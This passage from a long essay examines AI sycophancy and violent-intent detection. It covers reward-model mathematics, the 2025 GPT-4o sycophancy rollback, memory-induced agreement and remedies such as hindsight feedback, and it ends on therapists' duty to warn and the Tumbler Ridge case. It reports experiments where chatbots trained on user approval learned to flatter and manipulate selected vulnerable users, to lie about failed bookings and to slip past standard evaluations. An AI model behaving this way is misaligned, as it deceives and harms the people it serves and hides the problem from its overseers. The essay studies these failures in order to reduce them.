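|---|---|---|---|---|
| At once | 65% | 0.62 | 65% | 99.8% |
| A week later | 40% | −0.41 | 40% | 1.7% |

The percentages of users are invented, but they show why the timing of feedback matters so much. When the share of users who prefer the reply that takes their side falls by 25 percentage points, the assistant goes from almost always taking their side to almost never doing so. In the first row, the reward model represents everyone's choices correctly, yet the 35% of users who wanted the other reply almost never get it.

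The result also depends on how often the model took the user's side before training. The same training raises a rate of 1% to 83%, but raises a rate of one in a million replies to only about one in 2,000. Starting with a model that almost never endorses an unproven accusation is therefore much safer than starting with one that sometimes does.

Real training involves many possible replies and several kinds of reward, and it seldom reaches the ideal, so Shapira and colleagues also tested actual reward models. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, and generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake for each question. On about 30% to 40% of the questions, the agreeing replies got higher rewards on average. When the researchers had a model write several replies and kept the one with the highest reward, the model agreed with the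 user more often on those questions and less often on the others. Preference learning can therefore make a model more candid if the people giving the feedback reward candour.

Shapira and colleagues cite an analysis of human ratings that found raters favoured replies matching the user's beliefs, even after allowing for how truthful the replies were. They suspect the bias is strongest when people rate replies to their own messages, because people with mistaken beliefs tend to reward agreement with them. They haven't tested this, but it would apply to a woman rating a reply about her quarrel with her brother. A stranger paid to rate the reply has no stake in the quarrel, but might still reward agreement without noticing, since ordinary readers often overlook it in a sympathetic reply.

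### The GPT-4o update

ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users when OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model on April 24 and 25, 2025. The updated model flattered people, but OpenAI also lists more worrying effects, including "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions." The company changed the model's standing instructions on the night of April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day.

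OpenAI believes adding users' clicks to the rewards, together with other changes, weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The formula shows how that could happen. Suppose the main signal scores the balanced reply 0.3 higher than the one that takes the user's side, so a model trained on that signal alone would take the user's side about 5% of the time. If the company adds a click signal that scores the side-taking reply 0.62 higher, that reply's total score is 0.32 higher. With the same penalty weight, the trained model would take the user's side 96% of the time.

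Before the release, some expert testers told OpenAI that the model felt slightly off. The automated tests looked good, but none of those used to approve a release measured sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the update liked it, so OpenAI went ahead, which it later called the wrong decision. Asking users whether they liked the model was a poor way to catch the problem because OpenAI had just trained it to be liked.

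The clicks are a plausible cause, since a click usually comes too early to reflect the kind of regret that Anthropic found in conversations with Claude. But the episode doesn't prove that the clicks caused the problem, because the same update changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment.

### Training on simulated users

Experiments can isolate the effect of user approval, though so far they have mostly used simulated users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developers had already trained to be safe, and trained it further on approval from users played by another model. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot about problems such as anger, gambling, theft and violence, and approved when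 it supported what they wanted to do. Within a few rounds of training, the chatbot was encouraging them to do it and sometimes advising them how.

That result isn't very surprising, because the researchers had designed the users to reward harmful replies. But when only 2% of the users did so, the chatbot learned to identify them from background notes about each user and encouraged only them, while it gave the other 98% sensible advice. The notes described the minority as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, but the researchers report that the targeting also occurred without those descriptions. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between this chatbot and the original model.

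Two safeguards were only partly effective. Adding examples of safe behaviour did little, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but sometimes produced a subtler problem. In a travel-booking task, the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings and instead began to talk customers out of their trips. Similarly, a filter that removed every reply encouraging an angry user to take revenge might still leave replies that never mention the brother's side.

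Williams and colleagues gave their chatbot information about each user, but a company often doesn't know which users want agreement. In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) studied what a model learns in that situation. They used an existing system that trains empathetic chatbots by rewarding them for how a simulated user feels at the end of a conversation. Of its 500 user profiles, 24.6% describe someone who privately wants to hear that they did nothing wrong.

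The researchers varied only the share of these validation-seekers, using 0%, 12%, 24.6% and 50%. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, ten times in all, then tested it on 1,000 Reddit posts about personal conflicts. The forum had judged the writer to be at fault in half of them. A reply counted as an endorsement only if it said the writer was not in the wrong and didn't mention any fault of theirs.

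Before training, the model endorsed 34% of the writers who were at fault. Training without any users who wanted validation left the figure at 34% to 36%. Each 10-percentage-point increase in the share of users who wanted validation raised it by 3 to 4 points. Other research has found that training a model to be warm can make it agree more with false claims, but here empathy training had no such effect until some of the users wanted validation.

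The model could tell who was at fault as well as before, but it applied a lower standard for endorsing anyone. With the 24.6% mix, endorsements of writers who were not at fault also rose, from 61% to between 67% and 78%. Teaching the model more about fairness would therefore not fix the problem, because it needs a higher standard for endorsement.

Asking for honesty barely helped. In some tests, the writer added a request such as "if I'm in the wrong here, tell me directly." Among writers at fault, endorsement rose by 11 points for those who made such a request and by 13 points for those who didn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If a company trained its assistant this way, the woman couldn't rely on a candid answer even if she asked for one.

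When the researchers told the model during training what each user wanted, the results resembled those of Williams and colleagues. The model endorsed users who wanted validation at least 96% of the time, whether or not they were at fault, and endorsed other users less than before. So training can teach a model to flatter users who want agreement if it has information about who they are, and may teach it to flatter everyone a little if it doesn't.

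Replacing users' reactions with an outside rating may not solve this. Zhang and colleagues also trained models on ratings of the whole conversation by another model, which wasn't told what the user wanted or instructed to favour agreement. Raising the share of validation-seekers from zero to 50% then produced a 13-point rise in endorsement of at-fault writers who asked for honesty, compared with a 17-point rise when the reward was the user's feelings. The conversation still showed the rater how pleased the user was, which probably influenced its score.

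These experiments don't show how large the effect would be with real users, and the researchers tested mainly one small model. Five of the six publicly available empathetic models they could assess gave more endorsement to at-fault writers who asked for honesty than their starting models did, but they also differed from those models in other ways. Nobody knows what share of real users want to hear that they did nothing wrong, though it may well be higher among people angry enough to write to an assistant late at night.

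### What an assistant remembers about one user

Training changes a model for everyone who uses it, so the woman's thumbs-up on a savage letter may slightly change how the next model answers other people. A stored note that her brother is a thief affects only her own conversations, because it doesn't change the model.

Memory and training on approval can also combine. Williams and colleagues gave the chatbot its background notes in the form of a memory, and those notes allowed it to pick out the users who would reward harmful replies. A model trained on approval might likewise take the woman's side because its memory includes the note "prefers support to criticism."

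Even without that kind of training, memories can make an assistant more agreeable. *PersistBench* (2026) calls this memory-induced sycophancy, in which a stored belief or personal detail affects an answer that ought to be neutral. For example, the woman might ask how courts decide whether an elderly person was fit to sign a will, and get an answer that emphasises fraud because the assistant has a note about her brother.

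In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025), five models answered requests for personal advice with and without information from a user's earlier conversations. The conversations came from 38 American students, who each sent a chatbot an average of 90 queries over two weeks. When the models had a memory profile of the student, agreement rose by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT 4.1 Mini, but GPT 5.1 showed no significant change. Llama 4 Scout became 15% more agreeable even after artificial conversations unrelated to the student, so part of the effect may come from any long conversation.

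Sycophancy can also depend on how a system stores what a user said. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) reports that models with memory systems were more sycophantic than models that had the full earlier conversations, and that much of the increase came from the step that extracts what to remember. Extraction may do this by removing doubts and context. For example, "I think my brother lied to Mum, but maybe I'm being unfair" could become "user's brother lied to their mother."

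Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember*, studied what assistants write down by running 1,600 tasks with sixteen models on two systems that keep their own notes. In each task, a user made a claim in one conversation and asked related questions in a new one, where the assistant had only its notes. In one, a user insisted that throwing belongings away is never right, and the assistant saved the user's keep-everything method as a preference. When the user later wanted a decluttering guide for a client, the assistant advised the client to catalogue every item.

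When the assistant had saved the claim, its later answers relied on it in 68.1% of tasks, compared with 35.6% when it hadn't. Since the assistants chose what to save, the gap may partly reflect which claims they chose. But in 38.8% of tasks, the note gave the claim more authority than the user had given it, which is a clear error. Newer models did much better. With OpenAI's GPT-5.5, later answers relied on the claim in 71% of tasks on one system and 53% on the other, compared with 15% and 13% with GPT-6 Sol. Even in the newer models, the rate was more than twice as high when the assistant had saved the claim.

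Correcting the stored note worked better than correcting the assistant in conversation, but it lowered the rate by only about six points in the model Mao and colleagues tested. A strong instruction not to save the claim lowered the rate to that of tasks in which the assistant saved nothing. Not saving accusations made in anger therefore seems the better default.

The rule can't be to save nothing, because the assistant would then also forget the woman's request to make her wait a day whenever she is furious. It could save what she asks it to save and leave out what she only says about her brother. If it must keep the accusation so she can keep working on the complaint, the note should record who said it and when: "On 3 May, she said that her brother had misled their mother about the will. She has not yet shown any documents."

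### Penalising agreement

A company could subtract a penalty from the reward whenever a reply agrees with a false belief. Shapira and colleagues calculate the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement. In the two-reply example it is 0.62, which exactly cancels the side-taking reply's advantage, so the trained model would give that reply half the time, as it did before training. They prove mathematically that this penalty changes the trained model as little as possible, but they did not train a model with it.

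The method assumes that the developers know which beliefs are false and can detect agreement with them. That is reasonable for questions about capital cities, but in a family quarrel nobody knows who is right, and penalising all agreement would be unfair to users whose brothers did cheat them. Shapira and colleagues also note that mild endorsement is hard to distinguish from neutrality, and that a model in training may exploit any systematic error in the detector. Zhang and colleagues tried several penalties of their own, and the results varied between training runs.

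### Simulating hindsight

After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it would revise its feedback to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. Long-term satisfaction takes time to appear, so *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) simulates it. In the paper's main test, a chatbot advises a shopper who can't see all the details of three products. The shopper decides what to buy, another model simulates the outcome, and then the shopper rates the advice. The shoppers used in training were also simulated.

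In one case, a shopper wanted a television with 8K resolution, but none of the three options had it. A model trained on immediate ratings falsely said that two did, while a model trained on ratings given in hindsight said that none did.

The researchers then tested both kinds of model on 200 real people, who rated the advice from 1 to 5 before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement:

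| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Rate of regret | 64% | 23% |

People rated the two models about equally at first, so immediate ratings alone would not have shown which was better. The hindsight method helped in this setting.

This method depends on a model simulating the outcome well enough. Liang and colleagues argue that the simulation needn't be perfect, because its errors don't depend on what the chatbot said, so training doesn't reward the chatbot for raising false hopes. For a television, the simulation only has to check the specification. For the woman's letter, it would have to predict what the employer does, how her brother reacts, and how she feels about both. If the simulation relies on a generalisation of the kind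 Mill warned about, such as that sisters usually regret such letters, the assistant will learn to discourage them, including letters that would have uncovered a fraud.

The shoppers changed their ratings because they learned a fact, not because they calmed down. The experiment therefore supports giving people more information before they judge, but it doesn't show what an angry person would approve of after a night's sleep.

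### Asking real users later

A company could avoid simulation by asking real users a week later whether they were glad of the reply. But this would cost more than collecting clicks, which are free and arrive within seconds. A later survey needs users' consent and probably payment, and it delays every round of training. Williams and colleagues decided against experiments on real users because repeatedly releasing models and collecting feedback would be expensive and possibly unethical. To learn whether users regret sending a savage letter, the company would have to let them send it to people, such as the brother, who never agreed to take part.

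Missing survey answers are a less obvious problem, because users who regret a letter may have stopped using the assistant that wrote it. Suppose that a week later only 40% of all users prefer the side-taking reply, but they are twice as likely to answer the survey as the other 60%. Then 57% of the answers favour taking sides. With a penalty weight of 0.1, the trained model would take sides 95% of the time, compared with 1.7% if all users were equally likely to answer.

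People who do answer may be rationalising letters they have already sent, or their answers may reflect the assistant's own influence. The woman may approve of a reckless letter only because it happened to uncover a fraud. If the assistant instead talked her out of a complaint she should have made, she may rationalise that too, telling herself a week later that she was wise to wait.

These objections count against treating later approval as the truth, but immediate approval shares some of the same faults and is also affected by anger. A company could reduce the faults in later approval by surveying a random sample of users and following up with those who don't answer. It could include people who asked for a letter and never sent it, since they have less to justify. It could also show each person both replies without saying which one she received. Even a small survey could show that people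 regret the replies they approved, and the developers could then give immediate approval less weight.

### Asking people what they want

Social media companies have had this problem for longer than AI developers. Their systems mostly rank posts by engagement, meaning how likely a user is to reply, share or linger. People linger over posts they would rather not see, so a platform could instead ask them what they want to see.

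Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared two sets of tweets for each of 806 Twitter users: the first ten that Twitter's engagement-based system would have shown them, and the ten most recent from accounts they followed. Participants said how each tweet made them feel and whether they wanted to see more like it.

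The political tweets that Twitter's system selected expressed 0.75 standard deviations more anger than the recent ones and made readers 0.37 standard deviations angrier. Readers also wanted them less, by 0.18 standard deviations. When the researchers picked the ten tweets that each person said they most wanted, anger fell and happiness rose.

The tweets people asked for contained fewer attacks on their own political side but about as many on the other side. An assistant trained on what the woman says she wants could likewise spare her feelings and still be unfair to her brother. Milli and colleagues also tried taking account of people who hadn't answered the survey. When readers wanted two tweets equally, they chose the one less hostile to the reader's opponents, and this led to much less of that hostility.

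The method assumes, plausibly, that people's survey answers are more considered than their behaviour. But the participants judged tweets they had just read, not a week's use of Twitter, and they had only about twenty tweets to choose from, half of them selected by the engagement system. Switching to stated preferences might help assistants less, because a thumbs-up is already closer to a stated preference than lingering over a tweet. It would matter more for a company that trains its assistant to keep users talking.

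### Giving other people a veto

The remedies so far count only the user's judgement. In *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization*, Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues (2026) also consider how other people affected by a conflict would judge a reply. A model reads a message about the conflict, lists those people and keeps the three most relevant. It generates ten replies and simulates whether the user and each of the three would accept or veto them. The researchers then train the model to prefer replies that everybody accepts over replies that somebody vetoes.

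The training reduced sycophancy considerably. When users said they intended to do something harmful, the model endorsed it 3.4% of the time, down from 34.4%. Among Reddit posters whom the forum had judged to be in the wrong, the share the model cleared of blame fell from 75.0% to 34.1%. When given each side's account of the same conflict, the model told both people they were not in the wrong in 62.9% of cases before training and 26.6% after.

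The first of these results leaves out replies that took no explicit position. On messages about harmful intentions, Qwen3-8B, the main model the researchers studied, took a clear position in only 16% of its replies before training and 86% after. Much of the change was therefore from saying nothing definite to saying that the plan was wrong. That is still an improvement when a user announces a plan to hurt someone. A model the researchers trained to stay neutral often still comforted users and accepted their version of events. When a user said he had cheated on his girlfriend, it told him that his feelings were valid and said nothing about her.

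Although the trained model didn't lean towards criticism when it heard both sides of a conflict, it was also more likely than the original to blame Reddit writers whom the forum had cleared. This is the method's main risk for people with good complaints. A brother who really had cheated his sister would presumably veto any reply that supported her. The model would then learn to criticise her if the simulated sister accepted some criticism, and would learn nothing from her message if she vetoed all of it, because no reply would pass.

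The method also assumes that a model can simulate people from the user's description alone. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues acknowledge that the simulated people may reflect stereotypes, and that Reddit's verdicts don't represent every culture. In the woman's case, the model would have to simulate her brother from a message in which she says he cheated her.

The vetoes depend only on whether a reply endorses the user or pushes back, and a reply that only validates the woman's feelings does neither. A better veto would depend on whether the reply helps her wrong her brother, for instance by stating a guess about his motives as fact. He could fairly object to that even if he were guilty, but he would have no right to stop her from sending his firm a truthful complaint.

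## Can an assistant tell venting from intent?

Even a well-trained assistant has to judge whether the woman's message is an outburst or the start of a plan. Police officers, psychologists and school staff make similar judgements about threats. They rely more on what a person is doing than on what she says, but an assistant usually has little besides her words.

### How threat assessors work

The US publication *Threat Assessment* (Fein, Vossekuil and Holden, 1995) distinguished between making a threat and posing one. Many people who make threats have no intention or ability to carry them out, and some do it only to vent. Others pose a serious threat without ever making one.

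*Protective Intelligence and Threat Assessment Investigations* (Fein and Vossekuil, 1998) covers all 83 people known to have attacked, or come close to attacking, a prominent American between 1949 and 1996. None of the 43 who attacked had sent the target a direct threat. But two-thirds of the 83 had said or written something suggesting they were considering an attack, often to friends or relatives or in a diary.

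This is consistent with the Australian study of threats to kill, which counted how many threateners became violent, not how many attackers had made threats. Telling an assistant about a plan to hurt someone is more like writing it in a diary than threatening the target, so a person who would never warn her victim might still tell an assistant.

Almost all the 83 had grievances, but so do most people. Unlike most people, they had come to see an attack as a way to solve a problem, and they prepared for it over weeks, months or years. Assessors therefore look for signs that someone is moving from a grievance to a plan. Broadly, these are a specific target, access to the means, a time, preparation, and a narrowing of alternatives. Virginia DCJS, a state criminal justice agency, describes the last of these as increasing desperation that leaves a person seeing no alternative to violence. At one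 in the morning, the woman shows only the first of these signs. Her target is her brother, but nearly every family grievance is about a particular person.

*The role of warning behaviors in threat assessment*, by J. Reid Meloy and colleagues, proposed eight warning behaviours, which are changes in behaviour that show rising risk. *Warning Behaviors of Explicit Threateners*, by Almond, Zamany and colleagues (2026), tested all eight on 257 people in Canada and the United States who said in an online survey that they had threatened someone. Three behaviours each roughly tripled the odds of later violence: planning or preparation, a burst of activity concerning the target, and a first act of violence unrelated to the plan. But people who never became violent had also shown a fair number of warning behaviours. And a very small chance is still small when tripled, as the calculation in "Do violent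 wishes predict violent acts?" shows.

Schools provide the best evidence on whether trained people can tell venting from intent. Many American schools separate "substantive" threats, which are serious enough to need protective action, from "transient" ones. Transient threats include jokes, figures of speech and fleeting anger (Cornell, 2022, *School Threat Assessment*). In 14,126 Florida cases, about a third of the substantive threats involved an attack, compared with less than a tenth of the transient ones (*Student attacks following a school threat assessment*, 2026). Most school attacks do little damage. In another large study, summarised by CNA (2026), 7 of 177 student attacks caused serious injuries and 102 caused no injuries.

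So the distinction is useful but hard to draw from a written account. Burnette, Datta and Cornell (2018), in *The Distinction Between Transient and Substantive Student Threats*, had researchers read descriptions of 148 cases and classify them independently. Their classifications matched the schools' 70% of the time (0.53 after allowing for chance). The school teams could gather information that the researchers couldn't.

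An assistant is in the readers' position. Fein and colleagues advise investigators to consult the person herself, her relatives, neighbours, co-workers and earlier victims, and police and medical records. The assistant can't ring the woman's brother or ask her neighbour whether she has been sitting outside his office. But it can question her, and she may answer more frankly than she would with a police officer.

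### What models can detect

A person's wording gives some clues to whether she is venting, such as the all-or-nothing language described earlier. Chi and colleagues found that the same people expressed more distress when venting than when asking for advice, and used less language about helping or caring for others. These are averages over many posts, and a single message can easily show the opposite.

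Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, studied two small models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B. In some test messages the writer wanted to vent ("I'm not looking for advice, I just need to be heard"), and in others concrete steps. Kwon trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity just before it replies, to tell the two kinds of message apart. The probe was right 100% of the time with Qwen and 97% with Llama.

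The models didn't always act on the difference. When people wanted to vent, Qwen replied without offering solutions only 70% of the time, and Llama 88%. Both rates rose to 98% when Kwon adjusted the models' internal activity in the direction associated with venting. The information Qwen needed was evidently present in the model but often didn't affect its replies.

However, the wording often revealed the answer. A classifier that looked only at which words appeared, without using a language model, got 79% right. In a harder test, the writer's circumstances implied whether she wanted support or help, but she didn't say so. The probe's accuracy was 71% to 86% across six models, compared with 57% for the word-based classifier and 50% for guessing. The models offered solutions only slightly more often to people who wanted help. Llama, for example, offered them to 15% of those people and to 10%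 of those who wanted support.

Another of Kwon's experiments suggests that it helps when users say plainly what they want. It involved people who shared something they had made and wanted it acknowledged, not criticised. Qwen respected that wish 65% of the time with no instruction, 93% when told explicitly what the person wanted, and only 45% when told just to "consider what this person is looking for". An assistant may therefore do better to ask the woman what she wants than to try harder to guess.

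None of this detects danger. Someone may be about to hurt her brother even if she only wants to be heard, and a request for concrete steps may just be for help writing to a regulator. The woman's request for a letter would count as wanting a solution, but that doesn't make her more dangerous than if she were venting.

Ariel and Laban (2026), in *When Empathy Misses the Goal*, tested whether models give people the kind of help they ask for. They wrote 230 requests, put them to 18 models and scored 4,134 replies by hand. They were looking for goal displacement, where comfort replaces the help the user wanted. In one example, a frightened user has lost her job, has two months of savings and asks what to do first. A reply that displaces her goal tells her to take time to process it and reach out to friends, but never mentions claiming unemployment benefit.

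Raters detect this with a deletion test. They mentally strike out every purely supportive sentence and ask whether what remains is still a complete reply. If almost nothing remains, the reply gets the worst score. A warm reply can easily pass, and so can one that explains why a request would be unsafe. When users were distressed and faced a hard practical constraint, the seven models that Ariel and Laban classed as frontier failed 0.9% of the time, and three small open-weight models failed 33.3% of the time.

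In thirty-five of the requests, the control cases, the user only wanted to be heard, so the scoring was reversed and a model failed if it offered unrequested solutions. Failure rates ranged from 0% to 41.9%, and the frontier models averaged 8.2%. Models that did well on one task didn't always do well on the other. DeepSeek-V3 never displaced the help that users needed, but it gave unwanted solutions in 22.9% of the control cases.

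Companies have since replaced several of these models, and because the benchmark has 35 cases, a single reply changes a model's rate by about three percentage points. The benchmark also covers only the first reply to messages that Ariel and Laban wrote themselves, with the user's goal fixed in advance. The woman's goal isn't fixed, so an assistant could give her a page of sympathy when she wants the letter, or a page on contesting wills when she wants company.

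The most direct evidence on false alarms about violence comes from Moore and colleagues, whose model flagged 133 messages as expressing violent thoughts. Of these, 51 (38%) were false alarms, even though the researchers had set a high threshold to avoid them. For suicidal thoughts, 15% of the flagged messages were false alarms. All the users showed signs of delusion, so the rates may differ for ordinary quarrels.

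Systems can also miss dangerous people. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) acknowledges that automated detection may not fully capture intent or nuance, and that a user may pose an imminent risk without mentioning a target, means or timing. A company therefore can't clear users just because they show none of the signs assessors look for.

### OpenAI's safety summaries

Some evidence appears only across several conversations. If the woman asks for her brother's new address in a fresh chat in December, she may want to send him a Christmas card. The request looks different if she wrote the week before that she wanted to be waiting outside his door.

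OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes a system in which a model trained for safety reasoning writes short, factual notes, called safety summaries, about earlier signs of suicide, self-harm or harm to others. ChatGPT uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern, and may then calm the user down, withhold details or suggest something safer. OpenAI says the summaries are not meant for personalisation or long-term memory. It keeps them for "a limited time" but doesn't say how long.

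OpenAI tested the changes on difficult conversations designed to imitate high-risk situations, and measured how often ChatGPT gave the intended safe response:

| Type of risk | Improvement within one long conversation | Improvement across conversations (GPT-5.5 Instant) |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to others | 16% | 52% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 50% | 39% |

These figures are hard to interpret because OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates or say whether the improvements are relative or in percentage points. If ChatGPT responded safely 20% of the time before the change, a 52% relative improvement would bring it to about 30%. If it started at 60%, it would rise to about 91%.

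A more serious omission concerns false alarms. The test conversations imitated dangerous situations, so an assistant that treated every user as dangerous could have scored very well. OpenAI did check ordinary chats, and found that people had no meaningful preference between replies written with and without the summaries. That is reassuring for everyday requests such as recipes and homework, but false alarms are most likely to hurt harmless users who are furious with someone, and OpenAI reports no separate results for them.

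The summaries scored an average of 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. An average can hide a few bad errors, and assistants that keep notes often state a claim more firmly than the user did. "He should answer for this" could become "user intends to confront her brother". If so, the woman might find ChatGPT guarded a week later and not know why. OpenAI could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing how often ChatGPT refuses an angry user's harmless request because of a summary.

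### Four turns with the woman

The woman's first message, sent at one in the morning, contains a grievance and a target but no sign of a plan. She could be venting, fantasising or pursuing a settled aim. In a good reply, the assistant says that her anger is understandable and then asks, "Would you rather talk about it tonight or start on the letter? If it's the letter, what do you want his employer to do?" She can answer briefly, and the assistant needs her answer to write anything useful.

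Second, she answers that she wants the letter. Her brother is a solicitor, his own firm drew up the will, she has the emails, and she wants the firm to investigate. This suggests that her aim is settled and lawful. She may still hope he loses everything, but she is now asking for something the firm can properly do. The assistant should write the complaint, basing it on the emails. It can add, "You can send this now, but you may want to reread it in the morning." If she comes back at nine to correct a date, that is further evidence that her aim is settled, though the assistant learns very little if she never comes back.

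In her third message, sent at twenty to two, she says her brother has moved and won't tell the family where. She asks the assistant to find his address because she wants to be standing there when he hears about the complaint. This is the first real evidence of a plan, because she is trying to reach someone who is avoiding her and has a particular moment in mind. But she may only want to see him look ashamed.

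The assistant should refuse this one part and say so: "I won't help find where he lives, because he has chosen not to tell the family. The complaint doesn't need his home address, and if you go to court, a solicitor can advise you on reaching him. What are you hoping will happen if you see him?" It should then keep helping with the complaint. The refusal doesn't accuse her of anything and is right under all four readings, so the assistant needn't first decide which is correct. In *DelusionEval* (2026), a test of chatbots' behaviour with users who may be delusional, the small model GPT-5.4 Nano made a similar offer, proposing "lawful, non-violent next steps" such as gathering evidence or writing a complaint.

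Suppose she replies that she only wants to see his face, that she would never touch him, and that she is going to bed. That suggests she was venting. The assistant should say goodnight and tell her where the draft is, without questioning her further. It still shouldn't look for the address, because her brother's reason for hiding it hasn't changed.

But suppose she says in her fourth message that the firm will only protect him and the complaint was a waste of time. She adds that there is only one way he will ever face consequences, and she is doing it on Saturday. She has now named a day and ruled out the alternatives, shortly after trying to find out where he lives. Together, these details are much stronger evidence that she plans to hurt someone than any of them would be alone. She could still mean that she will denounce him at a family lunch, so the assistant should ask plainly, "Are you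 thinking of hurting him, or yourself?"

It should also urge her to stay away from him on Saturday and to ring someone she trusts tonight, or the emergency services if she thinks she might act. Because she believes nothing else will work, it should remind her that she can still go to the regulator or challenge the will in court. Fein and colleagues similarly advise steering a person away from seeing violence as an option, and being neither too friendly nor too harsh when questioning her. They warn that an interview can push a desperate person to act sooner if she feels time is running out, which is a reason for the assistant not to threaten her with the police. The section "When should a company tell the police?" covers whether the company's staff should read the conversation or refer it.

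### How the three positions judge these replies

A defender of taking the woman at her word would accept the opening question because the letter depends on her answer, but would object if the assistant kept asking once she had chosen. The defender would welcome the second reply, which gives her a letter ready to send and only one sentence of advice to reread it. The refusal in the third is harder for the defender to accept because she clearly asked for an address and nothing in her own wishes counts against giving it to her. To justify the refusal, the defender has to rely on Mill's harm principle. In the fourth, the assistant pleads with her although she hasn't asked for anything, and Mill expressly allowed such pleading.

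Someone who thinks an assistant should serve the aims a user endorses on reflection would like the first two replies best. If the user had asked in March to be made to wait whenever she was furious with her brother, they might also want the assistant to hold the draft until morning. The last two replies also suit a user who wants revenge but doesn't endorse that desire on reflection, since she would probably be grateful the next morning that nobody had helped her find him. But a user who does endorse it would still want the address in the morning, and her reflection gives the assistant no reason to withhold it or to talk her out of what she plans to do on Saturday.

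Those who put limits on both would judge the second reply mainly by whether the letter is accurate and goes to people with a proper reason to read it. They would care less whether she sleeps on it, though doing so may help her catch a mistake that would hurt her brother unfairly. They would defend the third and fourth replies whatever she wanted and however calmly she wanted it, because her brother is entitled to be safe and to keep his address from her. The refusal may delay her and leave her with a solicitor's fee if she is harmless, but if she isn't, the assistant can't take the address back once she has it.

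## When should a company tell the police?

The woman has now told the assistant that there is only one way her brother will ever face consequences, and that she is doing it on Saturday. The assistant can plead with her, but only the company can have someone read the conversation and decide whether to report it to the police. American therapists have faced a similar decision for fifty years, and courts and legislatures have given them rules for it.

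### The therapist's duty

In August 1969, Prosenjit Poddar told a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, that he was going to kill a young woman when she came home from Brazil. He didn't name her, but she was easy to identify as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain him. They held him briefly, thought he was rational, and let him go after he promised to stay away from her. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and Poddar killed her that October.

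Tarasoff's parents sued. In *Tarasoff v. Regents* (1976), the California Supreme Court ruled that therapists must take reasonable care to protect someone if they conclude, or by the standards of their profession should conclude, that a patient seriously endangers that person. Depending on the case, they might have to warn the victim, tell the police or do something else. The court accepted that therapy depends on confidentiality, but wrote that "the protective privilege ends where the public peril begins." The duty can require more than calling the police, which Tarasoff's psychologist had done before she was killed.

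Other states set different rules. Texas lets therapists tell the police or medical staff about a dangerous patient, but its Supreme Court refused in 1999 to make them liable for failing to warn the victim. In Washington, a 2016 ruling extended the duty to foreseeable victims whom the therapist had never heard the patient threaten. California later limited liability to cases where the patient has communicated a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim. It protects therapists who make reasonable efforts to tell both the victim and the police.

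Justice William Clark, who dissented in *Tarasoff*, predicted that patients would stop confiding and that violence would increase as a result. Some evidence supports him. In *Doing Their Duty* (2014), the economist Griffin Edwards compared states as their laws changed and estimated that a mandatory duty to warn raised homicides by 5%. This may be because patients kept quiet or because therapists avoided dangerous patients. But 5% of all homicides is a large effect for a rule that applies only to people in therapy, so other differences between the states may explain part of it. It is also hard to know what patients believed about the law, since many therapists misunderstood it. In a 1984 survey by Daniel Givelber and colleagues, many therapists thought the law always required them to warn the victim.

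### How a company differs from a therapist

The court based the duty on the special relationship between therapist and patient. A therapist has training, has met the patient, and can bring the next appointment forward or arrange a hospital assessment. An AI company has never met the woman and may not know her real name. Its usual choices are to do nothing, close her account or call the police.

An error rate of one in a hundred is also tolerable for a therapist with forty patients but not for a company with hundreds of millions of users, because at that scale even an excellent detector mostly flags harmless people (see "Do violent wishes predict violent acts?"). A therapist normally explains the limits of confidentiality at the first session, whereas the woman probably clicked past a privacy policy.

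In other ways the company has more reason to act than a therapist would. It has an exact record of everything she typed, including what she might have been too embarrassed to tell a person. Its product may also have contributed to the danger, for example by telling her every night for six weeks that her brother was a monster.

### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT account for "furtherance of violent activities". Staff reviewed whether the user had broken the company's rules and whether to tell the police. According to the Associated Press's *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago*, OpenAI considered going to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police. Its threshold for doing so was an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others, and it concluded that the case fell short because it found no credible or imminent planning. It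 banned the account without reporting it to anyone.

On 10 February 2026, the 18-year-old who had used the account killed her mother and stepbrother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a town of 2,700 people in British Columbia. She then went to the nearby school, where she killed a teaching assistant and five students before killing herself. OpenAI contacted the police after the attack. After the police named her, the company discovered that she had used a second account, despite a system meant to stop banned users from returning.

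Two weeks later, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that the company would refer the June account if it found it today. She said OpenAI had started revising its criteria with outside experts several months earlier and had made them more flexible. She also promised a direct contact for the Canadian police, better detection of returning users, and periodic checks of the automated system's sensitivity.

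The letter doesn't include what the attacker had typed. Without that, outsiders can't tell whether the reviewers misjudged alarming messages or correctly applied a threshold that was too high. It is also unclear whether the new criteria were in use before February. If they were, OpenAI could have used them to review the accounts it had banned for violence under the old criteria, and might have found the attacker's.

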